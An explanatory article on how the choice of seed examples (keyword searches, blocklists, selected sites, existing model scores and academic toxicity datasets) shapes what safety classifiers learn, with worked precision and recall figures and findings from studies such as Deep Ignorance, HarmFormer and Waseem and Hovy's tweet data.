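# How the choice of seed examples shapes what a safety classifier learns to call harmful

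## Why a safety classifier has to start from chosen examples

A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely a text or image is to be harmful under some definition. Companies run safety classifiers on social media posts, messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies, and web pages used to train new language models. The operator decides what counts as harmful, so one classifier may look for hate speech and another for advice on building weapons.

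Most safety classifiers learn what counts as harmful from examples. People label some texts as harmful and others as harmless, and training adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels. The training data doesn't include the policy the labellers followed. As OpenAI explained in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the classifier has to infer that policy from what the harmful examples have in common and how they differ from the harmless ones. If the harmful examples also share something irrelevant, such as a topic or a dialect, the model can learn to treat it as a sign of harm.

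A team trains the first version of a classifier on a set of labelled examples called the seed set. Harmful material is so rare that the team cannot expect to find enough of it by labelling content at random. The team therefore has to choose where to look, and that choice favours some kinds of harm over others.

### From a score to a decision

The score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and it has no effect until someone sets a threshold. In moderation, a score above the threshold can block a message, hide it or send it to a reviewer. The classifier's result need not be final. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find content on those topics, and a slower reasoning model then checks that content against a written policy.

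The other main use is filtering training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic scored every document in a pretraining corpus, the text from which a language model first learns, for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team removed documents that scored above a threshold and trained models from scratch on the rest. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in ordinary abilities. Guessing would give 25% on the hazardous-knowledge test.

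O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, screened documents with a keyword list before running their classifier, to save computing. In the late phase of training where they used both stages, about 91% of documents contained too few of the listed terms to reach the classifier, and the two stages together removed about 5%. Filters of this general kind are common. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found that toxicity classifiers were used to filter the training data of the Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models, among others. Wrongly deleting a web page from training data is harder to notice than a mistake in moderation, where the sender of a wrongly blocked message may complain.

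### Measuring the mistakes

Suppose that a classifier scores 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The share of harmful items, here 1%, is the prevalence. At the chosen threshold the results are these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 120 | 9,780 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 out of 200, or 40%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / (0.40 + 0.80), or about 0.53. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, here 120 out of 9,900, or about 1.2%.

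Accuracy is almost useless here. The classifier in the table gets 98.6% of messages right, but a model that flags nothing would get 99%. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, reject accuracy for this reason and warn that F1 can also hide a gap in what a classifier catches. Suppose ten of the 100 harmful messages attack one small religious group, and all ten are among the 20 the classifier missed. Those ten messages form a subgroup, a distinct part of the target class (the kind of content the classifier is meant to find). Recall on that subgroup is zero, but every figure in the table stays the same.

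A classifier with a low false positive rate can also have very poor precision. If recall and the false positive rate stay as they are in the table but prevalence falls to 0.04%, only four of every 10,000 messages are harmful. The classifier catches about three of them and also flags about 121 harmless messages, so its precision is below 3%. OpenAI noted in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that tests for rare diseases have the same problem, since even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones if one person in 10,000 is ill.

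*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ran an existing safety classifier over a large web corpus, and the classifier put 1.0% of documents in its most severe class. The project then had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-grade 975 of those documents. Claude confirmed 2.7% as severe and judged 61% benign, including safety data sheets, source code and web domain ownership lookups. Because the re-grading covered only documents the classifier had flagged, it could not show how many harmful documents the classifier had missed.

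Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, and the right balance depends on the use. *DETER* (2026) filtered medical text from a corpus as a stand-in for unwanted material. It set the threshold to remove 99% of medical documents, at a precision of 0.45. The threshold with the best F1 would have left 15% of those documents in the corpus.

### Why random sampling fails

A random sample would contain harmful and harmless examples in the same proportions as the classifier's inputs in use, but very few would be harmful. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 0.04% of the user prompts OpenAI sampled in 2022 involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) estimates that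 between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the label. OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT in October 2025 are similarly small, with 0.05% of messages showing signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% showing possible signs of psychosis or mania.

| Kind of content | Prevalence | Expected in 10,000 random items | Random items to label for 1,000 examples | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
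| Self-harm, user prompts | 0.04% | 4 | 2.5 million | Markov and colleagues |
| Hateful threats, user prompts | 0.017% | about 2 | 5.9 million | Markov and colleagues |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent, ChatGPT messages | 0.05% | 5 | 2 million | OpenAI |
| Psychosis or mania, ChatGPT messages | 0.01% | 1 | 10 million | OpenAI |
| Abusive tweets, rarest label | 0.1% | 10 | 1 million | Founta and colleagues |
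| Abusive tweets, commonest label | 3% | 300 | about 33,000 | Founta and colleagues |

These rates are rough, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the reported number a good deal when events are this rare. But the true rates would have to be about a hundred times higher before random labelling became practical for the rarest categories. Four examples of self-harm are too few to train a classifier on. They are also too few to test it on, because each miss lowers measured recall by 25 percentage points.

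Before any classifier exists, teams can find likely examples with a heuristic (a simple rule such as a keyword list), borrow an existing dataset, or have a language model write the examples. Borrowing does not solve the lack of a random sample. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) compared six abuse datasets in *Detection of Abusive Language* and found that none came from purely random sampling.

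A language model that reads the policy as it classifies needs no new labelled examples for each policy. OpenAI released open models of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, but reported that they are slow and costly to run over everything on a platform, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, the best detector was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model working from a written definition of harm, with an F1 of 0.96. It was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

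Even those two scores depend on chosen examples. The team had no labelled documents for testing, so they had language models write some by answering hazardous questions for the harmful class and ordinary science questions for the harmless one. When they later added the large model to the real filter as a second check, the filter stopped reducing hazardous knowledge. They suspected this was because the documents in the corpus differed from the test documents.

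### The training loop

Most teams start with the seed set and add to it. The usual procedure, in notation close to Silcock and Löwe's, is as follows.

1. The team assembles a seed set $L_0$ of labelled items, some of them harmful.
2. In round $t$, counting from zero, it trains a classifier $f_t$ on the labelled set $L_t$.
3. A selection rule picks a batch of $b$ new items from the pool, the large unlabelled collection.
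4. People label the batch, and the team adds it to $L_t$ to form $L_{t+1}$.
5. After $T$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, the team trains the final classifier $f_T$ on $L_T$.

The labelled data therefore grows by $bT$ items beyond $L_0$. Silcock and Löwe's experiments began with 100 seeds and ran for ten rounds of 100, for a total of 1,100 labelled items. If the selection rule uses the scores or other output of $f_t$, the procedure is called active learning. One common rule, uncertainty sampling, has people label the items whose scores lie closest to the decision boundary. Active learning is attractive because, as the table above shows, a classifier even slightly better than chance can find harmful items faster than random draws do. But the classifier that makes the first picks, $f_0$, has been trained only on the examples in $L_0$.

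### Wrong picks and wrong labels

The choice of examples in a seed set can mislead a classifier even if every label is correct. Wiegand and colleagues studied a widely used set of tweets labelled for racism and sexism, which its makers had collected using search terms. Many of the sexist tweets were about women commentating on football. They trained a classifier on the set and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them, but when they read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were abusive.

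The choice of seed examples can teach a classifier a false association, which shows up as a high false positive rate on one topic. It can also leave gaps. If all the hate speech in the seed set targets Muslims, the classifier has no examples of hate speech against Hindus or Jews, and its recall on those subgroups may suffer.

Labels can be wrong even when the examples are perfectly representative. Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions force annotators to rely on their own judgment, and that the resulting inconsistent labels interfere with the model's training. Founta and colleagues started with seven labels, including "offensive", "abusive", "aggressive" and "hateful", but cut them to four because annotators kept mixing some of them up in trial rounds. Experts also disagree with each other. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations as desirable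 or undesirable agreed 71–77% of the time. Because they rated a model's replies rather than users' messages, the figure is only an indirect guide to how well people would agree on a seed set.

A second annotator may catch a wrong label, but relabelling the football tweets would not fix a gap in the examples. The tweets labelled sexist are sexist, and the set lacks ordinary talk about football.

### Lock-in

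Lock-in occurs when a seed set's gaps or false associations persist after later rounds of labelling. It is not inevitable, because later batches may well add the harmless football tweets or the missing religions, and $f_T$ can then be free of faults that $f_0$ had. When lock-in does occur, three things can persist: the old examples, their influence on what people label next, and the idea of harm that annotators took from them.

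The old examples persist because the loop adds data and never removes any. In one experiment, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI started from 6,000 labelled public examples and added about 2,000 in each of three rounds, so the seeds still made up about half of the final set. Seeds can make up a much larger share of the harmful examples. Half of Silcock and Löwe's 100 seeds were harmful, and they expected 1,000 more randomly selected examples to include only about ten harmful ones. The seeds would then be one eleventh of the data but about five sixths of the harmful examples.

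$L_0$ influences selection through the classifier's scores. A classifier trained only on hate speech against Muslims may give hate speech against another religion a confidently low score. A rule that selects items with high or borderline scores then skips it, nobody labels it, and $f_1$ has the same gap after training. Deleting $L_0$ at the end would not undo this, because the early classifiers helped choose the later batches. Picking every batch at random would prevent it, but the table above shows what that would require.

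Annotators can keep applying the idea of harm they learned from the seed set even if the team deletes the old examples and the selection rule works well. Markov and colleagues write that OpenAI needed its initial data both to build the first model and to train annotators. Someone who learned what self-harm looks like from a narrow set of examples may mark an unfamiliar form of it as harmless, so a well-chosen example enters the training data with the wrong label. OpenAI held regular calibration sessions to review disputed cases and clarify its instructions, which can correct such habits as long as somebody disputes the case. If the same annotators also label the test set, the classifier's failure to flag that form of self-harm will be scored as correct.

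## Finding the first examples on the web with keywords and filters

A web crawl is a copy of public web pages, collected by a program that follows links. Crawls contain hundreds of millions of pages, so a team that wants seed examples first selects a subset where harmful pages should be more common, then labels pages from it. There are four main ways to select this subset.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What can never come out |
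|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | A few words or phrases that someone thinks of | Pages that contain them | Harmful pages that use other words |
| Blocklist | A long list of unwanted terms and a minimum number of matches | Pages with enough matches | Harmful pages with too few matches |
| Selected sites | A list of sites, forums or archives | Pages from those places | The same harm published elsewhere |
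| Existing model's score | A trained or prompted model and a threshold | Pages that score above the threshold | Harmful pages that the model scores low |

The last column shows the limits of the seed set, because labellers can discard harmless pages from a slice but cannot label harmful pages that are missing from it.

### Keywords

Keyword search takes the least effort, but its results can be skewed even when the keyword looks right. Silcock and Löwe give the example of searching news articles for coverage of contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to be useful. "Birth control" looks precise, but articles that use the term lean heavily towards Catholic views on contraception. A team could confirm that nearly every hit is about contraception and still train a classifier that has seen little of the other coverage. The team can't correct the skew directly by searching for the missing coverage,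 because it doesn't know what the first search missed.

A search for hate speech has the same weakness. Searching for slurs will find openly abusive posts but miss a post that politely calls for the expulsion of a religious minority.

People are also bad at thinking of keywords. In *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, King, Lam and Roberts (2017) asked 43 people, mostly politics students, to list words that would pick out posts about Obamacare, the US health reform, from 10,000 tweets containing the word "healthcare". The participants could look at a sample of the tweets. The median list had eight words. Together the lists contained 149 different words, 66% of which appeared on only one list. In a second task, on the Boston Marathon bombings, the median list had seven words, and 59% of the words appeared on only one list. No two people produced the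 same list.

These differences affected what the searches found. King and colleagues ran each of the 43 Boston lists as a search and measured the average sentiment of the tweets it returned by counting positive and negative words. Some lists returned tweets that were very negative on average, while others returned fairly positive ones because they caught expressions of community spirit after the attack. Two people with the same instructions could therefore seed a classifier with quite different tweets about the same event.

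People probably struggle to think of keywords because of a known effect in memory research. One word helps people remember related words, but several words at once block recall of the rest. People still readily recognise a good keyword when they see one.

The participants were students working on news topics, so a moderation team that spends months on a list should do better. Pooling lists also helps, since the typical participant thought of only about one in twenty of the group's words. But people who post harmful content have a reason to change their words once a list exists. King and colleagues describe how Chinese users got around censorship of the artist Ai Weiwei's name by writing "AWW", or the Chinese word for "love", which sounds like "Ai".

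In their remedy, a program suggests words and a person chooses among them. The user starts with a reference set of documents on the topic, perhaps found by a simple search. The program trains several classifiers to tell the reference set from a larger collection, then picks out the documents in that collection that at least one classifier mistakes for reference documents. These are likely to be on the topic too. The program ranks the words that distinguish them from the rest, and the user picks the useful ones and repeats the process. This avoids the problem of recall, but because the classifiers learn the topic from the reference set, the method may still miss documents that have little in common with it.

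### Blocklists and the recall ceiling

A blocklist is a list of terms that an operator wants to keep out of a dataset or off a platform. A team can also find seed examples by labelling the pages the list would block.

Keyword matching ignores context. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical article on suicide prevention that a filter flags as toxic because of its keywords. Blocklists can also disproportionately remove text in certain dialects, as the one used for the C4 web corpus did with African American English. For these reasons, teams often add a classifier as a second stage and run it only on the pages that match.

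The second stage improves precision, but it cannot raise recall above the share of harmful pages that the first-stage heuristic passes on. Final recall is $r_h \times r_c$, where $r_h$ is that share and $r_c$ is the share of the passed-on harmful pages that the classifier flags. If the heuristic passes on 80 of 100 harmful pages and the classifier flags 95% of those 80, the system catches 76. Better training could recover the four pages that the classifier missed, but not the 20 that never reached it.

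A team can easily overlook the ceiling. If it builds its test set from pages that passed the heuristic, it will measure a recall of 95% when the true figure is 76%. A heuristic that catches 80% of harmful pages overall may also miss one subgroup entirely because that subgroup's vocabulary is not on the keyword list.

If the classifier runs only on pages that the heuristic selects, it cannot catch any harmful page the heuristic misses. A team that uses keywords only to find training examples, and then runs the classifier on every page, may catch harmful pages that contain none of the keywords. But the team cannot count on this, because the classifier was not trained on any such pages.

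*Deep Ignorance* ran a blocklist before its classifier. The team wanted to remove text that could serve as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons, and started from a published collection in which experts had separated papers on sensitive topics from general biology papers. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the sensitive papers, and a second pass confirmed that each term was relevant on its own. The team then kept only the terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in sensitive papers, which left 6,178 terms.

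*Deep Ignorance* words the matching rule in two ways. In most places, a document goes to the classifier if it contains two or more listed terms, but one sentence requires "more than two". The version published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, keeps both wordings. EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind the work, gives the rule as two or more in its summary, so the team probably used that. Of the roughly 410 million documents in the main pretraining corpus, 91.58% (about 375 million) had too few listed terms to count as a match, and the filter kept them without further examination.

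The blocklist limits how much the filter can remove. In the late phase of training, 9.36% of documents matched the blocklist. The blocklist and classifier together removed 2.02% of documents with the classifier's threshold at 0.5, and 4.96% with it at 0.0105, the setting in the team's main design. Lowering the threshold to zero would remove the maximum, 9.36%.

The team measured the blocklist's recall at 98%, which would make the ceiling high, but the test documents favoured the list. Most of the sensitive ones were papers from the collection that had supplied the terms, or versions of those papers that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. The rest were web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so it was bound to catch them all. Adding them raised measured recall from 98.02% to 98.21%, the increase expected if it did. The figures therefore don't show how many sensitive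 web pages contain fewer than two listed terms.

The classifier's training set has the same gap. About 60,000 of its roughly 198,000 documents were pages from the web corpus, and all of those had first matched the blocklist.

Indirect evidence suggests that the filter missed little of what it was meant to remove. On a multiple-choice biology test, from which the team had removed questions that models could answer from the choices alone, a model trained on unfiltered data scored 43%. Models trained on filtered data scored about 34–35%, and guessing would give 25%. If the blocklist had missed most of the relevant knowledge, the filtered models should have learned it. However, the test questions and the blocklist terms came from the same collection of papers, so a topic missing from that collection would be missing from both.

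### Selected sites

A team can also collect examples by source instead of by keyword, such as posts from a forum known for abuse or papers from a specialist archive. This method finds harmful pages whatever words they use, but it misses pages from other sources. It also makes the harm hard to tell apart from the style of the source. *Deep Ignorance* describes this problem in its own collection, which consisted almost entirely of scientific papers. It used a model to rewrite papers in other formats because a classifier trained only on papers might fail on lecture transcripts or news articles.

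Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined selected sources with ordinary web pages. They put the number of annotated training examples at about 10,000, but describe them as GPT-4-labelled in one place and expert-annotated in another. Their appendix gives a larger mixture:

- 30,000 pages from FineWeb, a cleaned web corpus
- 3,000 posts from the forum 4chan, with 125 from each of 24 categories of unsafe or toxic content
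- 3,000 toxic examples from ToxiGen, a research dataset of machine-written statements
- 3,000 comments labelled as toxic from the Jigsaw dataset

The mixture includes the 9,000 toxic items because FineWeb supplied few toxic examples. Many of FineWeb's pages had already passed simple toxicity filters, and most of them served as safe examples. Much of the harmful text in the mixture is forum posts, comments and short statements, while most of the harmless text is web pages. A classifier can do fairly well on this data by learning to tell comments from web pages, which would not help it find harmful web pages.

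To filter the corpus, Maini and colleagues scored pages from 0 to 5 with two models and kept the higher score. One model was a small classifier trained on the annotated examples, and the other was Qwen 2.5-7B, a general language model that followed written scoring instructions. Because either model can flag a page on its own, recall cannot fall below that of the better model. If each model missed 20% of harmful pages and their misses were independent, together they would miss only 4%. A false alarm from either model also counts, which Maini and colleagues accepted because they wanted high recall. Putting a blocklist in front of a classifier has the opposite effect, since both stages must flag a page and recall cannot exceed that of the weaker stage.

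Their two models probably miss more of the same harms than that calculation assumes. The small classifier learned from GPT-4o-mini's scores, and Qwen followed the same instructions that produced them. The team also used GPT-4o-mini's scores as the correct answers in testing. If GPT-4o-mini rates some kind of harm as safe, both models may well miss it, and the test would not reveal the mistake.

### Sampling by an existing model's score

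Instead of choosing words or places, a team can run an existing model over a sample of the crawl and take the pages with the highest scores. The pages it finds depend on what that model already recognises. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, caught 51% of the toxic pages in a test set of web pages built by Mendu and colleagues. They attribute the misses to its training, which focused mainly on hate, sexual content and bias. A team that took its harmful examples from Perspective's high scores would leave out about half of the toxic pages in such a collection, and its own classifier would see few examples of the kinds of harm that Perspective misses.

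Selecting pages with high harm scores can also bring in harmless ones. When Maini and colleagues tried Llama 3.1-8B as a scorer, it gave a page about a student's robotic sunglasses 4 out of 5 for harm, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. Llama models overrated harm so often that the team chose Qwen instead.

A team can avoid an absolute cut-off by including some low-scoring pages in the sample. It can also have a model label everything, which is close to what Mendu and colleagues did at Microsoft. They wrote a detailed prompt for GPT-4o and used it to label 3 million pages, one million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. From these they selected 258,000 pages, leaving out many of the safe ones, and trained a much smaller classifier called HarmFormer. (The sizes they give for the training, development and test sets add up to 281,000, so at least one of the figures is wrong.)

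With labelling on this scale, a team can find enough examples of a rare class without keywords. Mendu and colleagues estimate that 2.1–4.1% of pages in web corpora are toxic, so 3 million typical pages would contain roughly 60,000 to 120,000 toxic ones. Their labels also include a middle category, "topical", for pages that discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, as a news report or a medical guide might. These pages give the classifier harmless examples on the same subjects as the harmful ones, which the football tweets in the previous section lacked.

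The prompt's errors now play the part that gaps played in a keyword list. A toxic page that the prompt fails to recognise can still enter the training set, but with the wrong label. Two experts labelled 491 test pages by hand, and against their labels the prompt found 79% of the toxic pages. It did much better on some kinds of harm than on others:

| Kind of harm | Prompt's recall against expert labels | HarmFormer's recall against the prompt's labels |
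|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 61% | 44% |
| Ideological harm, such as misinformation | 57% | 57% |
| Sexual content | 87% | 88% |
| Illegal activities | 77% | 75% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 83% | 88% |
| All toxic content | 79% | 81% |

Some figures in the middle column are based on few pages; the experts found only 12 toxic pages about self-inflicted harm, for example. The gap between sexual content and hate is still large, so HarmFormer learned from a more complete set of sexual pages than of hateful or violent ones.

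The last column measures how well HarmFormer reproduces the prompt's labels, because those labels were the answer key for that test. A toxic page that HarmFormer flags but the prompt missed counts as an error. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of how much toxic content both steps catch, about 64% overall and 27% for hate and violence. Unlike the limit set by a blocklist, these figures are not strict limits, since HarmFormer reads every page and may catch some that the prompt missed.

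Most of the 491 expert-labelled test pages had also been through a filter. Mendu and colleagues chose them from about 50,000 candidates, which they got by running a second, deliberately broad prompt over a million random pages. The prompt had flagged all of the roughly 200 pages they checked it on, but they had found those pages by typing the topics into search engines. The check is therefore weak evidence that the prompt would catch harmful pages that nobody would think to search for.

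The labelling prompt's results were more encouraging on data from another source, OpenAI's public moderation test set of 1,680 short texts, where it had a recall of 91% and a precision of 72%. That set covers sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, but not misinformation, which is one of the prompt's weaker areas.

### Whose names each filter removes

Developers of large language models use many versions of these methods. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and sorted the filtering they described into eight strategies:

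- using only authoritative sources, such as Wikipedia
- choosing web documents by a rule, such as links that Reddit users had upvoted
- keeping pages that resemble high-quality text
- toxicity classifiers
- word lists and other rules
- lists of banned web addresses
- human involvement in building the dataset
- an internal safety policy

Few recent reports give enough detail for anyone outside the company to reproduce the filter.

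Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on samples from Common Crawl. They identified the people named in each sample, matched them to records in the public database Wikidata, and grouped them by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. The table shows the share of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
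|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

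With each of the five word lists and toxicity classifiers, a group of women lost the largest share of its mentions, though the difference is tiny for Perspective. Women account for about 21% of mentions in the samples, but about half of those that profanity-check flagged. If a team trained a classifier with these flagged sentences as its harmful examples, women's names would appear far more often in those examples than in ordinary text.

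Part of the reason is what the filters look for. The Shutterstock list's most common matches concerned pornography, while HateBase's were more about racism and misogyny. Among Western women, the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed pornographic actors most often, although that was not one of the group's most common occupations in the samples. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted removals without judging whether each sentence was harmful, so the differences do not by themselves show that the filters made mistakes. The counts also cover only named people with a Wikidata record, so they leave out anyone mentioned only as a member of a group.

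The toxicity classifiers also often flagged different sentences. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. If two teams sampled from the same crawl, each using a different one of these tools, they would therefore start with largely different sets of harmful examples.

The last two filters, which keep documents that resemble Wikipedia or OpenWebText (a collection of pages linked from Reddit), removed more mentions of men. They are a poor guide to harm, since about nine in ten of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful passed the Wikipedia filter, and 69% passed the OpenWebText one. A team that looked for seed examples among the pages these two filters rejected would miss most of the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers flag.

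## What academic toxicity datasets teach, and how they were sampled

Instead of searching for its own seed examples, a team can use a dataset that researchers have already labelled, as OpenAI did when it started an experiment from 6,000 public examples. The team then inherits the researchers' choices about where to look. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse. In 73, the researchers picked posts by keyword. In 26, they took posts sent to pages or accounts likely to attract hate, and in 25, they took posts by particular users. Many of the datasets combined methods, and 70 drew on Twitter.

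Four datasets from 2016 to 2018, three of tweets and one of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, show how such choices affect a classifier. Researchers still use them. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, extended the Wikipedia comments for a contest on the machine learning site Kaggle, and *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) uses the contest's 159,571 labelled training comments as a benchmark. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) uses comments from a later Jigsaw contest to test language models as judges of toxicity.

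Perspective API, a toxicity scorer, grew out of the same Wikipedia project. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 29 that use it to filter pretraining data. Jigsaw is closing the service at the end of 2026.

### Where the four teams looked

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, began by searching Twitter by hand for slurs and other terms about minorities. From the results they picked out terms that often appeared in hateful tweets, along with a few prolific users. Their 17 search terms included "feminazi", "islam terrorism", "victim card" and "MKR", short for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted many sexist tweets. The team retrieved 136,052 tweets over two months and labelled 16,914 of them. They hoped the searches would also return harmless tweets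 containing the same words.

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, started from Hatebase, a list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech. They collected the timelines of 33,458 Twitter users who had used a listed term, then randomly sampled about 25,000 tweets containing such terms. Every tweet in the dataset, harmless or not, therefore contains a Hatebase term. The tweets that their classifier rated most clearly harmless were included because Hatebase lists words such as "bird" and "charlie".

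Most of the tweets were rude without being hateful. The classifier found 61% of the hate speech, and 44% of the tweets it labelled as hate speech were actually hate speech. It recognised anti-black racism and homophobia fairly well but often missed hateful tweets without slurs or curses, and hatred of less common targets, such as Chinese people. Davidson and colleagues recommended a shorter, more precise word list for anyone who has to use one. A shorter list would waste less labelling effort but would find even less of the hate speech that uses other words. They also called for training data with hateful examples that don't contain particular keywords.

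Founta and colleagues came closer to a random sample. They collected 32 million tweets over 11 days in 2017, removed spam and other unsuitable tweets, and drew 70,000 of the rest at random. They then added 10,000 tweets that had a strongly negative tone and at least one word from two lists of offensive terms. One of the lists was Hatebase, so some of the same vocabulary shaped the harmful examples in both datasets.

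In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) labelled 37,611 random Wikipedia comments and found that only 0.9% were personal attacks. They added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks, and 16.9% of these were attacks. By these figures, the random comments make up a third of the dataset but supplied only about 340 of its attacks, while the blocked users' comments supplied about 13,200, or about 97%.

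| Dataset | Source | Size | Share abusive | How the team found examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Twitter | 16,914 | 32% (20% sexist, 12% racist) | 17 search terms and a few prolific users |
| Davidson and colleagues | Twitter | 24,802 | 83% (mostly offensive, about 6% hate speech) | Hatebase terms in selected users' timelines |
| Founta and colleagues | Twitter | 80,000 | Nearly 20% of annotators' judgments | Random tweets, plus negative tweets with offensive words |
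| Wulczyn and colleagues | Wikipedia | 115,737 | 11.7% | Random comments, plus comments by blocked users |
| Jigsaw's Kaggle extension | Wikipedia | 312,737 | 9.6% | Extension of the row above |

Two teams that use the same dataset may not get the same examples. Wiegand and colleagues used a copy of the Founta data with 59,357 tweets, of which 14% were abusive. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) used a copy in which about 37% of the tweets were abusive or hateful, excluding spam. Founta and colleagues had planned to add more of the tweets selected for negative tone and offensive words, which may explain the difference.

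Datasets also change when tweets are deleted, because some researchers share only the tweets' ID numbers. In *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets*, Wich, Eder and colleagues (2021) found that 37% to 58% of the tweets in each English dataset they could check were no longer online, and that abusive tweets had disappeared more often than harmless ones. A team that downloads such a dataset years later may get fewer harmful examples than its makers had, and perhaps milder ones.

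### Football, a cooking contestant and one prolific author

The classifier described earlier, which flagged 70% of new tweets about football or sport, was trained on the Waseem and Hovy data. At most 5% of the new tweets were abusive, so its precision on them was no more than about 7%.

Wiegand and colleagues traced the problem to particular words by using pointwise mutual information, which measures how strongly a word $w$ goes with a class $c$:

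$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The fraction is how often the word and the class occur together, divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. About 35% of the tweets in their copy of the data were abusive, so for a word that occurs only in abusive tweets, the fraction is 1/0.35, or about 2.8, the highest possible value.

In the Founta data, the ten words most closely tied to abuse are all swear words, slurs or insults. In the Waseem and Hovy data, the top four are "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", and the top ten also includes "sport" and "driver". Two other datasets collected by topic show similar patterns. "Hollywood" and "CBS" are closely tied to abuse in one of them, because of antisemitic claims about who controls the media, and common Arabic personal names are closely tied to abuse in the other.

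Waseem and Hovy themselves noticed a "sampling effect" in their data, where many of the sexist tweets came from viewers of *My Kitchen Rules*. Their classifier worked with short strings of letters, and one of its five strongest signs of sexism was "kat", from the name of a contestant on the show, Kat.

The tweets' authors varied even less than their topics. More than 70% of the sexist tweets came from two accounts, and 99% of the racist ones came from a single account. None of the 17 search terms is about football, so the football tweets may well have come from these prolific accounts rather than from the keywords. A classifier can do well on such data by learning how three people write. Two other groups had proposed classifiers that used information about the author as well as the text, but had tested them only on this dataset.

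This concentration of authors seems unusual. Wich and colleagues found no similar concentration in the Davidson or Founta data, though they could check only the tweets that were still online.

Wiegand and colleagues tested how much the classifier relied on accidents of sampling by deleting words from the data and retraining it. Removing 25 topic words unrelated to abuse lowered F1 from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it from 80.5 to 76.3. The search terms had become clues to the labels, sometimes in unexpected ways, with "WomenAgainstFeminism" linked to abusive tweets and "gamergate" to harmless ones. The searches were meant to find both harmful and harmless uses of the same words, but they only partly succeeded.

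The classifier kept most of its original score after both deletions, but the team had removed only the most obvious clues. Its score fell further on other datasets. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the abusive and harmless classes for three of the six datasets compared.

| Trained on | Tested on Jigsaw's Wikipedia data | Tested on Founta | Tested on Waseem and Hovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's Wikipedia data | 88.2 | 85.8 | 60.3 |
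| Founta | 84.7 | 87.3 | 64.8 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 61.2 | 60.9 | 80.5 |

The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy data scored between 53.0 and 61.7 on the other five datasets. These scores are worse than they look, because a model that flagged nothing would score about 47 on the Wikipedia data.

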